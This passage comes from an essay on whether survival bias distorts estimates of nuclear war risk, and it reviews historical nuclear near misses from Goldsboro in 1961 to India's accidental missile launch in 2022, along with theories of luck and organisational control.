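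A harder problem is that fatal eruptions change how many people ever live. The two best-known principles for such cases have different implications here. The self-sampling assumption says you should reason as if you were a random draw from some group of observers, called the reference class. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence favours hypotheses on which there are more observers. The self-sampling assumption by itself leads to the doomsday argument, which holds that we would be unusually early members of a very long-lived species, so humanity probably won't last that long. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) defends this argument and derives an annual risk of global catastrophe above 0.2%, without using any data on missiles or false alarms.

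Thomas prefers to leave these puzzles aside. He would keep the ordinary practice of matching beliefs to known chances and not worry about what someone with no idea who they were should think. He admits this is bound to be controversial.

Lukas Finnveden tested the argument with a counter-example in the discussion of Rose's post *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), which shares the paper's title. He imagined two planets, each lasting at most two periods, that face the same risk of extinction after the first period, either 1/2 or 1/10. Someone initially thinks the two values equally likely, then learns that they are alive in the second period. Under the self-indication assumption, their probability for the higher risk falls from 50% to 36%, as it would if the disaster had threatened nobody's life. Under the self-sampling assumption, it falls only to 39%.

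Trammell, another participant, replied that the three-point gap comes from the doomsday argument, which makes users of the self-sampling assumption more pessimistic from the start, and that survival still lowers their estimate of the risk. Finnveden found this convincing, but thought that a narrower reference class could probably restore the shadow. If you count only people living at the same stage of their planet's history, and there are many planets, then some people will reach that stage even if the risk is high, so being one of them is almost no evidence about the risk. Finnveden called this a "wild" choice, and neither he nor Trammell thought that the 2010 paper had argued for it.

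Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, propose a method that combines parts of both principles. They multiply the probability that a person with exactly your memories exists by the probability that you are that person rather than someone else in the reference class. The first factor makes survival count as evidence. They also argue that the choice of reference class doesn't affect the substantive conclusions if the class is large enough for the question. That condition seems to rule out a class restricted to one stage of history.

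The most direct reply to Thomas is to reject the first step of the argument and treat our existence as given. On this view, survival is no evidence about P, so nothing cancels the bias in the record. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) describes the same dispute over whether the existence of life is evidence or should be assumed from the start, and its own argument has to reject the second option.

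Treating survival as given leads to bad decisions, though. Suppose there are two six-chamber revolvers, one with a single bullet and one with five. You pick one at random, spin the cylinder, pull the trigger at your head and survive. Now you must play again, with either gun. If your survival were no evidence of which gun you had, you would have no reason to keep it and would swap if paid a dollar. But players who plan to keep their gun have a 36% chance of surviving both rounds, compared with 14% for those who plan to swap. A view of evidence that leads people to swap is hard to justify, so Thomas has the stronger argument.

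### How much of this applies to nuclear war

Even if Thomas were wrong, the shadow would cover only part of the nuclear record. People outside the blast survived Hiroshima and Nagasaki and described what had happened. A terrorist bomb or an accidental explosion would also leave plenty of witnesses. Ćirković and colleagues list global nuclear war as an existential risk, but their definition includes disasters that permanently and drastically limit humanity's potential without killing everyone. They focus on natural hazards and say that deep history generally tells us little about man-made ones. Tegmark and Bostrom explicitly exclude nuclear annihilation from their bound.

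Anyone who insists on correcting for survival can calculate the size of the correction. Let p be the annual probability of nuclear war and Q the chance that a war leaves people able to study the record. Given survival, the chance of finding no war in 81 years is ((1 − p)/(1 − p + pQ))⁸¹. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a corrected upper limit.

| Chance that a nuclear war leaves observers | Upper limit on the annual probability |
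|---|---|
| 100% | 3.6% |
| 90% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 7.0% |
| 10% | 27% |

If nine in ten nuclear wars would leave survivors, correcting for survival bias changes the risk estimate less than starting the count in 1955 instead of 1945 does. The correction is large only if most nuclear wars would leave no survivors, which is a much stronger claim than saying they would kill most people in the countries that fought them.

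A believer in the shadow could argue that Q should reflect personal survival. Many people now living in Moscow or Washington would have died in a large war, or never been born, so perhaps they should use a much lower Q. But they can discuss the evidence with a real-life Jill, someone who has read the same history and lives in a remote country that such a war would have spared. It would be strange if the two had to disagree about the risk of war because one lived nearer to a target.

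In Ćirković and colleagues' model, when the chance Q of surviving an eruption is unknown, each eruption that people survive makes a very low Q less plausible. Similarly, a long list of nuclear near misses makes it less plausible that nearly every near miss leads to war, though how much less depends on which incidents belong on the list. Secrecy hides some incidents, but that gap in the archives doesn't depend on whether anyone survived.

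### Surviving one round

Survivors of Russian roulette shouldn't conclude that the game is safe, but the reason doesn't depend on an anthropic shadow. Suppose you don't know whether a revolver is empty or has one bullet in its six chambers. You are certain to survive one pull of the trigger if the gun is empty and have a 5/6 chance if it is loaded, so surviving favours the empty gun by only 6 to 5. If you already know that there is one bullet and you spin the cylinder before every pull, the risk in the next round is still one in six, however many rounds you have survived.

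The same is true of risks that people usually survive. Someone who drives home drunk and arrives safely has learned very little about the danger, because most such trips end safely whether the chance of a crash is 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. The evidence is weak because it comes from a single trip. Selection hardly affects it, since the driver would probably have survived a crash too.

By Thomas's argument, the peaceful end of the Cuban missile crisis counts as evidence, but it is still a single trial. We could learn far more from finding out which weapons were ready in that crisis, who could have fired them and what stopped them than from the outcome of another crisis.

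## Case histories of nuclear near misses

Dozens of incidents since 1945 could, by at least one account, have ended in a nuclear explosion or nuclear war. The number depends on what counts as a near miss, and the three best-known collections use different criteria.

### What the collections count

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan studied how the American military managed its nuclear weapons. He asked whether large organisations can run complicated and dangerous systems for decades without a serious accident. He looked for failures in the bomber patrols, the warning systems and the alert during the Cuban missile crisis, and he took a failure seriously even if several more things would have had to go wrong before anything exploded. He didn't try to count the total number of failures, and almost all his evidence is American.

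Lewis and Pelopidas list 13 cases between 1962 and 2002 in which somebody contemplated using nuclear weapons and nearly did so through misjudgement or misperception. They exclude accidents to the weapons and the Berlin crisis of 1961, which they attribute to deliberate hedging by both sides. They include cases without equipment failure, such as the Arab–Israeli war of 1973, when, according to an Israeli official's aide, Defence Minister Moshe Dayan asked to prepare a nuclear demonstration and Prime Minister Golda Meir refused. Other examples are the Soviet coup of 1991, when the plotters kept Mikhail Gorbachev's nuclear briefcase for three days, and two confrontations between India and Pakistan over Kashmir.

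Baum and colleagues collected the broadest set of cases, with 60 incidents. They define nuclear war as one state attacking another with nuclear weapons, and they include events that might have led to such a war. Accidents and terrorist plots can count as possible triggers, so the set includes a bomber crash in North Carolina, the Aum Shinrikyo cult and a false missile alert in Hawaii.

Dividing either total by the number of years would not tell us how often the world comes close to nuclear war. The longer list mixes events of very different severity, and the shorter one may include only a small part of the true number, as Lewis and Pelopidas themselves warn. Little is publicly known about incidents in China or North Korea, which Lewis and Pelopidas don't take as a sign of safety. Britain and the United States look worse than they otherwise might because they have published more.

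### Goldsboro, 1961

In the late 1950s the US Air Force wanted to keep some of its bombers on continual alert, fully armed with a new type of bomb that had the nuclear material sealed inside. In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave assurances that four separate control mechanisms had to operate before such a bomb could explode, and called the risk of an accidental explosion a "negligible factor".

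One night in January 1961, a B-52 broke in half over eastern North Carolina and two hydrogen bombs fell out near Goldsboro, according to CNN's *Newly declassified report details how two nuclear bombs nearly detonated* (2014). The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina* reports that such a bomb had 260 times the power of the bombs dropped on Japan.

Engineers at Sandia, the weapons laboratory, examined the remains and worked out what had happened inside each bomb. Their analysis appears in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). The Archive, a research group at George Washington University, uses freedom-of-information requests to get secret documents released.

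Both bombs had their arm/safe switches set to "safe". Each also had safing pins, which someone normally had to pull out before the bomb could begin to arm. As the aircraft broke apart, lanyards attached to the pins pulled them out. On the first bomb, this freed a generator to supply electric power, and the fuzing sequence began. The parachute opened, and the bomb came down almost intact. Its arm/safe switch, still set to "safe", prevented a nuclear explosion.

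The second bomb fell without a working parachute, so its timer never started the high-voltage battery needed for detonation. Hitting the ground turned the indicator on its arm/safe switch to "armed" but also damaged the switch contacts, which had to be intact for the weapon to explode. The Archive at first described this bomb as the closer of the two to exploding, then corrected itself after hearing from Eric Schlosser, a journalist who had written a history of nuclear accidents. The second bomb is still important because it showed that a crash could move the type of switch that had kept the first from exploding.

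The head of the bomber force had already complained about the lanyards in 1959, mainly for operational reasons, and a programme to remove them was under way when the B-52 crashed. The Sandia analysts urged the Air Force to remove them faster.

Parker Jones, who supervised Sandia's nuclear weapons safety department, reviewed the accident in 1969. Connecticut Public (2013) quotes his conclusion that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had stood between the United States and a major catastrophe. He also judged that this type of bomb was not safe enough to carry on airborne alert. The switch worked as its designers intended, but they had meant it to be one of several barriers, and the crash had disabled others. According to the Archive, the same type of switch had failed in other incidents.

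The crash was public knowledge from the start. *Document Reveals 1961 Nuclear Close Call Over North Carolina* notes that the Air Force said at the time that there was no danger of a nuclear explosion. Schlosser gave Jones's memo to the Guardian in September 2013, and the Archive published the Sandia analysis in June 2014, 53 years after the crash.

### Submarine B-59, 1962

In October 1962, American reconnaissance planes found Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the US Navy blockaded the island. On the 27th, the most dangerous day of the crisis, at least four events could have started a nuclear war, and President Kennedy and his advisers knew about only two of them.

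One danger they missed was aboard four Soviet diesel submarines, which had left the Kola Bay on 1 October with nuclear torpedoes. Lewis and Pelopidas say each submarine carried three. The National Security Archive (2022) says each carried one, which agrees with a Soviet planning report of September 1962. American ships hunting for submarines dropped practice depth charges as a signal to surface. Washington had told the Soviet Union that it would do this, but nobody passed the message on to the submarine commanders.

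The best-known account of the crisis aboard the submarine B-59 comes from Vadim Orlov, who led its radio-intercept team. *Recollections of Vadim Orlov* describes the boat underwater with its batteries almost flat, temperatures of 45–50°C in most compartments, and men fainting in the bad air. Depth charges had been exploding beside the hull for about four hours when a stronger blast convinced the crew that they were finished. According to Orlov, Captain Valentin Savitsky, who could not reach the General Staff in Moscow, ordered the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo to make it ready, shouting that the war might already have begun. Savitsky then consulted Vasili Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, and Ivan Maslennikov, a political officer, and decided to surface.

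Arkhipov gave a different account at a Moscow conference in 1997. In his talk, published in *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, he placed the dangerous moment after B-59 had surfaced. An American plane flew 20 or 30 metres above the conning tower, switched on powerful searchlights and opened fire with its cannon. Arkhipov said that the captain could have instinctively ordered an emergency dive, and that once the boat was submerged, nobody would have asked whether the plane had been firing at it or past it. But the searchlights had blinded the men on the bridge, so the captain could not give orders. By the time he could see, it was clear that the plane was firing past the boat. Arkhipov did not mention helping to calm the captain.

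Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, gave the Archive a third account in 2012. He agreed with Arkhipov that the danger came on the surface, and with Orlov that Savitsky called for the nuclear torpedo. In Ketov's account, Savitsky panicked on the conning tower and ordered an urgent dive, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the order for the nuclear torpedo never reached the torpedo officer.

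None of these witnesses is ideal. Orlov was on board but didn't see the exchange on the conning tower, and Ketov was on a different submarine. Arkhipov was there, but he was defending the navy against a newspaper story that he considered a smear. Baum and colleagues also cite an account by the historian Svetlana Savranskaya, in which Arkhipov helped calm Savitsky but the submarine was never close to firing. The important disagreement is over whether Savitsky gave the order to someone who could carry it out, as Orlov says, or only called for the weapon in a panic.

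The rules for using the torpedo are also uncertain. Lewis and Pelopidas report that firing it required the agreement of three senior officers on B-59, but only two on the other boats. If that is right, Savitsky could not have fired on his own authority, and the obstacles to a launch included a formal rule as well as Arkhipov's calm.

The submarine commanders drafted a report for Moscow that December and left the incident out. A Russian newspaper published Orlov's story in 1995, but it drew wide public debate only after a 2002 conference in Havana.

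### Two spy planes and an unseen arsenal

On the same day, Captain Charles Maultsby was flying an American U-2 spy plane near the North Pole to collect air samples from a Soviet nuclear test. The northern lights made it hard to navigate by the stars. According to Lewis and Pelopidas, an unidentified voice on the radio then gave him directions that would have taken him deeper into Soviet territory. He grew suspicious and asked for a code, but nobody answered. When he picked up Russian music, he realised where he was and turned for Alaska.

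During the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet MiG fighters chased the American U-2 pilot Charles Maultsby for 300 miles until they had to refuel. The US Air Force sent two F-102 fighters to find him and escort him home. Because the Alaskan command was on raised alert, ground crews had replaced the fighters' ordinary air-to-air missiles with nuclear ones. Only the President could authorise their use, but each F-102 pilot flew alone and could fire one by pressing a few buttons. Scott Sagan concluded that the discipline of the individual pilot was the only control left.

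Maultsby ran out of fuel and glided clear of Soviet airspace. He had crossed the border at 07:59 Alaskan time, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara did not hear about it until just after 09:40. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, complained in a letter to Kennedy that his forces could easily have taken the plane for a nuclear bomber. Radio Moscow broadcast the letter the next day, so the public soon learned of the flight. Far fewer people knew what the American fighters were carrying until Sagan's book described it three decades later.

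Soviet officers in Cuba shot down a second U-2 with an anti-aircraft missile without permission from Moscow, killing the pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Kennedy's advisers had already discussed bombing an anti-aircraft site if a U-2 was shot down, and some now wanted to do it. An attack would have killed Soviet soldiers and might have led to an invasion of the island. Kennedy decided to wait. The public learned of the plane's loss immediately, but Soviet participants did not explain who had given the order to fire until more than twenty years later.

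The danger that Kennedy's advisers understood least came from the Soviet force's short-range nuclear weapons in Cuba. Besides the long-range missiles that American planes had photographed, the force had dozens of nuclear warheads for these weapons, which it could have used against troops on a beach or ships offshore. American commanders were planning an invasion without knowing about these warheads. Lewis and Pelopidas record that on 27 October the British chiefs of staff expected the Americans to invade in two days.

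The invasion never happened, because on 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw his missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove missiles from Turkey. The officials in Washington who chose the blockade and the deal didn't know about the battlefield nuclear warheads in Cuba, so they designed neither measure to prevent a clash involving them. Soviet veterans publicly revealed the warheads in 1992, at another conference in Havana.

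### The NORAD alarms, 1979 and 1980

NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, began linking its warning systems by computer in 1972. On 9 November 1979 its screens showed a massive Soviet attack.

NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow got into the live warning display. The computers then automatically sent the false warning to other command centres. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake, an account that the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls a distortion.

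In a memorandum to President Carter, attached to *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote that officers noticed inconsistencies within about a minute. NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the radars that should have detected them showed nothing, and the early-warning satellites, which were working normally, showed no launches. Officers held a Threat Assessment Conference, the second of three stages in the American procedure, and dismissed the alarm in less than six minutes. They did not call the Missile Attack Conference, which would have brought in the President.

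By then ten fighters had taken off, as had the President's airborne command post, without the President on board. Accounts conflict on whether the alarm went any further. Kimball (2019) writes that American bombers and missiles went on full alert, while Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had done so. Another publication by the National Security Archive reports that, eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way, which is difficult to reconcile with Brown's six minutes. Brown had access to the records, but he was also defending his department, and he said the incident provided considerable reassurance about the system.

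The story reached the press within two days. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to Carter that the mistake was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote that such false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that people's complacency in handling them disturbed him.

In the early hours of 3 June 1980 the computers produced another false warning of an attack. NORAD continually sent other commands messages reporting how many missiles it had detected. The number was normally zero, but some of the zeros had turned into twos, so the messages reported first two missiles and then 200. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started their engines. The airborne command post taxied into position but did not take off, and this time no fighters launched. The satellites and radars again showed nothing unusual, and commanders called off the alert.

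A second false warning came three days later. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) reports that officers dismissed it before it reached a Threat Assessment Conference, although some crews had already started their engines. The Pentagon blamed a faulty chip that cost 46 cents. But Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected chip fail again. He warned that another malfunction might cause another false alert, but expected people to catch it before anyone did anything irreversible.

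The two June alarms have been public for years, but a third, smaller one on 28 May stayed secret until the Archive published Brown's memorandum in 2012.

The most famous detail from these alarms is a telephone call to Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. His military assistant, William Odom, woke him at about 3 a.m. to report a Soviet attack, then called again to say that 2,200 missiles were on their way. Brzezinski was one minute from telephoning the President when Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems showed nothing. Robert Gates, who had worked on Brzezinski's staff, wrote in his memoirs that exercise tapes caused the alarm, which would date the call to November 1979. The Archive accepted that date in 2012. Lewis, Pelopidas and Kimball place the call in June 1980. In their account, Odom first reports 220 missiles and then 2,200, and the faulty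 chip would have produced numbers made up of twos and zeros. This makes June more likely but doesn't prove it.

Sagan criticised the Pentagon's habit of blaming false alarms on a cheap chip or a careless technician. He argued that officers might have reacted more strongly if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time or if the alarm had come during a crisis. In 1980, journalists asked what would happen if Soviet officers saw the American bombers getting ready and raised their own alert in response. A defence official could say only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

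### Petrov and Able Archer, 1983

On the night of 25 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was covering another officer's shift at the control centre for the Soviet early-warning satellites. Shortly after midnight, the system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. When Petrov checked, the system still indicated that the warning was correct.

Lewis and Pelopidas say that the rules required Petrov to inform his superiors of an attack immediately, because the leadership would have only eight to ten minutes to retaliate. He reported a false alarm instead, because Soviet doctrine expected an American first strike to involve far more than five missiles and the system could not pick out the missiles' exhaust trails. He then had to wait 15 to 20 minutes to find out whether he was right. He later suggested that the satellite had probably mistaken reflected sunlight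 for launches.

The satellite and the computer checks had failed, and no second sensor revealed the error in time, as the radars had at NORAD, so much depended on one man's reasoning. But we don't know what would have happened if he had passed the warning on. Someone further up might also have concluded that it was false, and General Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet command-and-control officer, recalled that such alarms were frequent. Full details of the incident became public only many years later.

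Six weeks after Petrov's alarm, NATO held an exercise called Able Archer, in which its headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Relations between the Soviet Union and the United States were already very bad. A Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner in September, killing 269 people, and the United States was about to put new missiles in Europe. Soviet intelligence was running a large operation to look for signs of a surprise attack and had considered that NATO might disguise one as an exercise.

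Parts of the Able Archer exercise could have looked to Moscow like preparations for war. The United States had just flown 19,000 soldiers to Europe under radio silence in a related exercise, NATO commanders moved to their wartime headquarters, and some staff referred to bomber flights as nuclear "strikes". Reagan's advisers had taken him out of the exercise because they worried about how Moscow would see it. Soviet air forces in Eastern Europe raised their alert level on 8 and 9 November, and intelligence officers in Moscow mistakenly told their London station that American bases had gone on alert.

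Accounts conflict on how frightened Soviet leaders were. Oleg Gordievsky, a Soviet intelligence officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, told his British handlers that Moscow was taking the possibility of an attack seriously. A British defence intelligence paper of 1984 called the Soviet reaction unprecedented. But General Andrian Danilevich, who worked at the Soviet General Staff at the time, insisted that there was never a "war scare" there and that nobody expected an immediate attack. An intelligence estimate from 1984 also found that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war. Some historians believe the intelligence services kept alarming reports from the generals, in which case these accounts could all be partly true. The seriousness of the incident is hard to judge without the Soviet leadership's own records, which remain closed.

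Lewis and Pelopidas quote a former CIA chief historian who credits Gordievsky's warnings with keeping things under control. The exercise nevertheless ran to its end on 11 November, and Soviet speculation about an attack stopped then. The public learned about the episode in stages, and in 2013 historians were still getting British and American documents released.

### A research rocket and a stray missile

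On 25 January 1995 Norwegian scientists launched a rocket to study the northern lights. It was much larger than their earlier rockets and used a stage from a retired American missile. On Russian radars it looked very much like a missile from an American submarine.

Norway had warned its neighbours in a letter five weeks earlier, giving the launch period and the expected landing area. The head of the Russian General Staff, General Mikhail Kolesnikov, complained to the press that the letter gave no precise time. Lewis and Pelopidas think it more likely that the letter never reached the radar operators. Within minutes of the launch, officers brought President Boris Yeltsin one of the three briefcases used to authorise a nuclear launch. A single missile made little sense as an all-out attack, but it might have been meant to blind Russia's radars before a larger attack.

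Yeltsin and Kolesnikov discussed the rocket by telephone for several minutes and followed its path until they could tell it would land outside Russia. The radars had given them accurate information, and they had enough time to use it. Kolesnikov spoke to the press the same day, so this is one of the few cases the public heard about immediately.

On 9 March 2022 the Indian Air Force accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan, which, like India, has nuclear weapons. The missile came down near the town of Mian Channu. It had no live warhead and killed nobody. Pakistan's air defences tracked it, and the Pakistani military announced the incident on 10 March. India acknowledged it on 11 March and blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. An Indian inquiry later found that officers had departed from standard procedures, and the air force dismissed three of them.

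Procedures failed to prevent India from accidentally launching a BrahMos missile into Pakistan, and communication failed afterwards. Pakistan complained that India had not told it about the accident immediately, although the two armies had a hotline. The missile had no warhead, which limited the damage, and Pakistan chose not to retaliate. BrahMos missiles normally carry conventional explosives, so the main danger was that Pakistan would mistake the missile for the start of an attack. The two countries were not in a crisis that week. Pakistani commanders might have been much less willing to wait if the missile had arrived during the 2001–2002 standoff, when the two countries kept a million soldiers at high readiness for ten months.

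### Which faults recur, and what stopped them

The table gives the most likely interpretation of each case. The Goldsboro entry describes the first bomb. A designed barrier is equipment or a procedure put in place to catch this kind of fault.

| Case | What began it | What stopped it | Last safeguard | When public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldsboro, 1961 | Bomber broke up in the air | Arm/safe switch stayed at "safe" | Designed barrier | Crash at once, details 2013–14 |
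| B-59, 1962 | Practice depth charges or warning fire taken for an attack | Arkhipov calmed the captain | Judgement | 1995, widely in 2002 |
| Maultsby's U-2, 1962 | Navigation error | He glided clear before a clash | Circumstance | Flight at once, nuclear missiles later |
| U-2 over Cuba, 1962 | Soviet officers fired without permission from Moscow | Kennedy delayed retaliation | Judgement | Loss at once, unauthorised order decades later |
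| Battlefield warheads in Cuba, 1962 | US invasion plans overlooked them | The crisis ended first | Circumstance | 1992 |
| NORAD, 1979 | Test data on live screens | Officers checked other sensors | Designed barrier | Within days |
| NORAD, 1980 | Suspected chip failure | Officers checked other sensors | Designed barrier | Two alarms early, a third in 2012 |
| Petrov, 1983 | Sunlight taken for missile launches | Petrov reported a false alarm | Judgement | Years later |
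| Able Archer, 1983 | Exercise resembled preparations for war | The exercise ended | Circumstance | In stages |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Rocket taken for a missile | Radars tracked it away from Russia | Designed barrier | Same day |
| Indian missile, 2022 | Accidental firing | No live warhead, no deaths, no crisis | Circumstance | Next day |

The most common problem is that something harmless looks like an attack. This happened in six of the eleven cases, or seven if we include Maultsby's plane, which Khrushchev said could have been mistaken for a bomber. Replacing a broken part would not have helped in most of them, because they arose from things that still happen, such as NATO exercises, scientific rocket launches and sunlight reflecting off the Earth.

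A second fault, poor communication, often made the first one worse, because the people who could have explained the event did not reach the people worried about it. The submarine commanders never heard about the practice depth charges, and the Russian radar operators apparently never saw Norway's letter. McNamara did not learn that Maultsby had entered Soviet airspace until more than an hour and a half later. India had a hotline to Pakistan but still left Pakistan to find out for itself what the missile was.

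The last safeguard was a designed barrier in four of the eleven cases, a person's judgement in three, and an unplanned circumstance in four. Someone else could easily classify them differently. In the two NORAD cases, the satellites and radars were a designed barrier, but officers still had to believe them over the screens. Yeltsin likewise had to be willing to wait. If those three cases count as judgement, Goldsboro is the only one that a designed barrier stopped. On the other hand, the B-59 case could move from judgement to design if three officers really had to approve a launch.

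The tally is also weak evidence about near misses in general, because famous cases are not a random sample. A fault that a barrier stops at the first step will probably never become famous. Shulman's remark about how common false alerts were suggests that officers dismissed many alarms that are missing from all three collections. The known cases therefore probably make designed barriers look less effective than they are. But there may also be secret cases in which every barrier failed and something unplanned prevented a disaster.

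## Luck or control in the disputed cases

People can agree on all the facts of a nuclear incident and still disagree about what it shows. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert. One put its unit on alert, while staff at the others recognised the order as a mistake. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) takes this account from a book by Valery Yarynich, the former Soviet officer who also recalled frequent false alarms.

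Optimists emphasize that nearly thirty crews caught an error, while pessimists are concerned that a faulty machine could change a missile division's alert level and that one crew believed it. They disagree about what would have happened in worse circumstances, which the file does not record.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

In *The Limits of Safety*, Scott Sagan tested two theories of how organisations handle dangerous technology. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed one of them after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear power station. Perrow argued that in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, small faults will sooner or later combine into a serious accident, however good the staff are. In a complex system, the parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators may not notice. In a tightly coupled system,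 each step follows the last so quickly that there is little time to intervene. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal accidents" because they come from the structure of the system, not because they are frequent.

Extra safeguards may not solve the problem, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. Sagan's best example comes from the American early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. To guard against a false alarm, the US Air Force kept a bomber circling nearby. If the radar went silent, the crew could say whether an attack had destroyed it or its communications had failed. In 1968 a bomber on this duty crashed near the base. Bennett, in *Historical Case Study*, notes that the chemical explosives in its nuclear weapons went off, and that a nuclear explosion so close to the base could have caused a false alarm of an attack.

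Sagan added that organisations often learn little from such events, because officers have careers to protect and secrecy keeps one unit from hearing about another's mistakes.

The rival theory came mainly from researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, who studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers. They found organisations that did hazardous work for years with very few serious failures. Leaders in these organisations put safety first, people checked one another's work, and junior staff could stop an operation that looked wrong. Crews trained constantly and studied their errors.

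Some of the Soviet record fits this picture. Podvig reports that two missiles with nuclear warheads exploded in their silos in 1967, and that an official account lists no others. Crews installed a warhead only after the missile was in its silo and fueled, which left fewer chances to damage an armed missile. Around the time of the Soviet collapse, the military brought thousands of short-range warheads back from abroad and from the other former republics, apparently without an accident, although some incidents may have gone unreported.

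Sagan concluded that the American record fitted Perrow's theory better. The Berkeley findings also may not carry over to nuclear command. An aircraft carrier's crew launches and lands planes every day, so it soon learns which habits are dangerous. Nobody has that kind of practice at deciding whether to fight a nuclear war. Bennett makes a similar point about airlines and anaesthesia, where studying near misses has saved many lives. Those fields have plenty of incidents to learn from, and hardly anyone in them is trying to cause a disaster.

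Commanders are readier to believe a warning in a crisis, and according to Bennett they also have less time to decide and fewer safeguards. Years of handling false alarms well in peacetime are therefore weak evidence of how the same people would perform in a crisis like that of October 1962.

Podvig describes a source of safety that fits neither theory well. Soviet operators knew that their warning systems were unreliable, so they tended to treat strange signals as malfunctions. Better equipment would presumably produce fewer false alarms, but crews might be more likely to believe them.

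### Luck as what control cannot explain

Benoît Pelopidas, who co-wrote the Chatham House study of near misses, uses "luck" for good outcomes that control cannot explain. If a safety device fails, or no rule covers what is happening, and the disaster still doesn't occur, that isn't a success for the device or the rules. When an officer prevents a launch by ignoring his instructions, his decision may be wise and not at all random, but the outcome isn't a success for the system that gave him those instructions.

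In *The unbearable lightness of luck*, Pelopidas (2017) argues that three failures to learn from nuclear crises leave people overconfident that such crises are manageable. His main case is France, where he finds some of the sources of this overconfidence especially acute. He challenges the common assumption that the mere presence of nuclear weapons frightens leaders into caution. He also thinks that scholars often infer what must have happened in a crisis from deterrence theory, so he checks unpublished French documents on 1962. He thinks the problem is more pressing now that the last senior participant in the Cuban missile crisis has died.

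A weakness of this definition is that it treats luck as whatever control doesn't explain, so the amount of luck in a case depends on how much we know about the controls. A historian who has found only the officer's decision will see luck, while another who later finds the procedures above him may see several layers of control. A case can also turn out to involve more luck than it seemed to, if the archives show that a celebrated safeguard was switched off that night.

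### Prudent leaders

In *“On the brink”—really?*, Tertrais (2017) rejects the claim that the world owes its survival to luck. He reviewed 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents, and ranked the incidents from "not-so-close" to "very distant". He thinks the people in charge of nuclear weapons have been responsible and careful, with rare exceptions.

But the exceptions matter a great deal, because the caution of many commanders can't undo one commander's decision to fire. Even if most leaders were prudent, we still need to know why, and whether their successors will be too.

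A common explanation for the absence of nuclear war is that the weapons themselves made states cautious. Nonfiction.fr's *The Past and Future of Nuclear Deterrence* reports that Tertrais, in a later book, credits nuclear weapons with helping to preserve peace. According to *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019), some scholars go further and write of a "nuclear revolution", arguing that nuclear weapons suppress the temptation to escalate at every level of a crisis. In *How Dangerous?* (2020), Gavin attributes a similar argument to the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and Robert Jervis. They argue that very few political goals are worth a nuclear war, so states may push their claims for a while but will back off far short of one.

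The Cuban missile crisis gives this view some support. Katzenstein (2025), in *The Missiles of 1962*, points out that the United States had about 17 times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union. Khrushchev still sent missiles to Cuba, and Kennedy took smaller risks to remove them than a simple calculation of strength would have justified. Katzenstein thinks that by the end the two men were less afraid of each other than of a war neither had chosen.

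That fear only makes sense if leaders do not fully control events. The economist Thomas Schelling built a theory of bargaining on this point. No sane government would deliberately start a war that would destroy it, so a threat to do so is hard to believe. But a government can credibly threaten to let a crisis become more dangerous, because everyone might then lose control of it. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Pauly and McDermott, 2023) includes accidents and problems of self-control among the sources of that danger. Deterrence can therefore make leaders cautious and still depend on a real risk of disaster, so Tertrais and Pelopidas may each be partly right about the same crisis.

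Fear of retaliation does not explain all the restraint, either. Bennett lists 12 contexts in which leaders seriously contemplated using nuclear weapons. In eight of them, including the wars in Korea and Vietnam, the opponent had no nuclear weapons of its own. Some of these opponents had a nuclear-armed ally, but retaliation by an ally was a less direct threat, and still nobody used the bomb. Perhaps leaders saw little military value in it or thought it morally unacceptable. Gavin, who is generally sceptical of alarm about nuclear weapons, admits that nobody really knows why there has been no thermonuclear war. He notes that historians still disagree about the causes even of a war that did happen, the First World War.

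### A test for closeness

These disputes become more manageable if we ask whether a plausible change of person, timing or equipment would have changed the outcome, and how many independent barriers remained when the danger stopped. Two barriers are independent if whatever defeats the first leaves the second working. Three officers reading the same faulty screen count as one barrier, or little more than one.

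People can still argue about what is plausible. It helps to allow only changes that nearly happened, or that did happen somewhere else.

**Petrov's alarm, 1983.** This incident is a good case for control, although the usual story is that one man's judgement averted a nuclear war. In Podvig's reconstruction, the computer seems to have sent the alarm automatically up to the General Staff, and Petrov's opinion that it was false went up afterwards by the same route.

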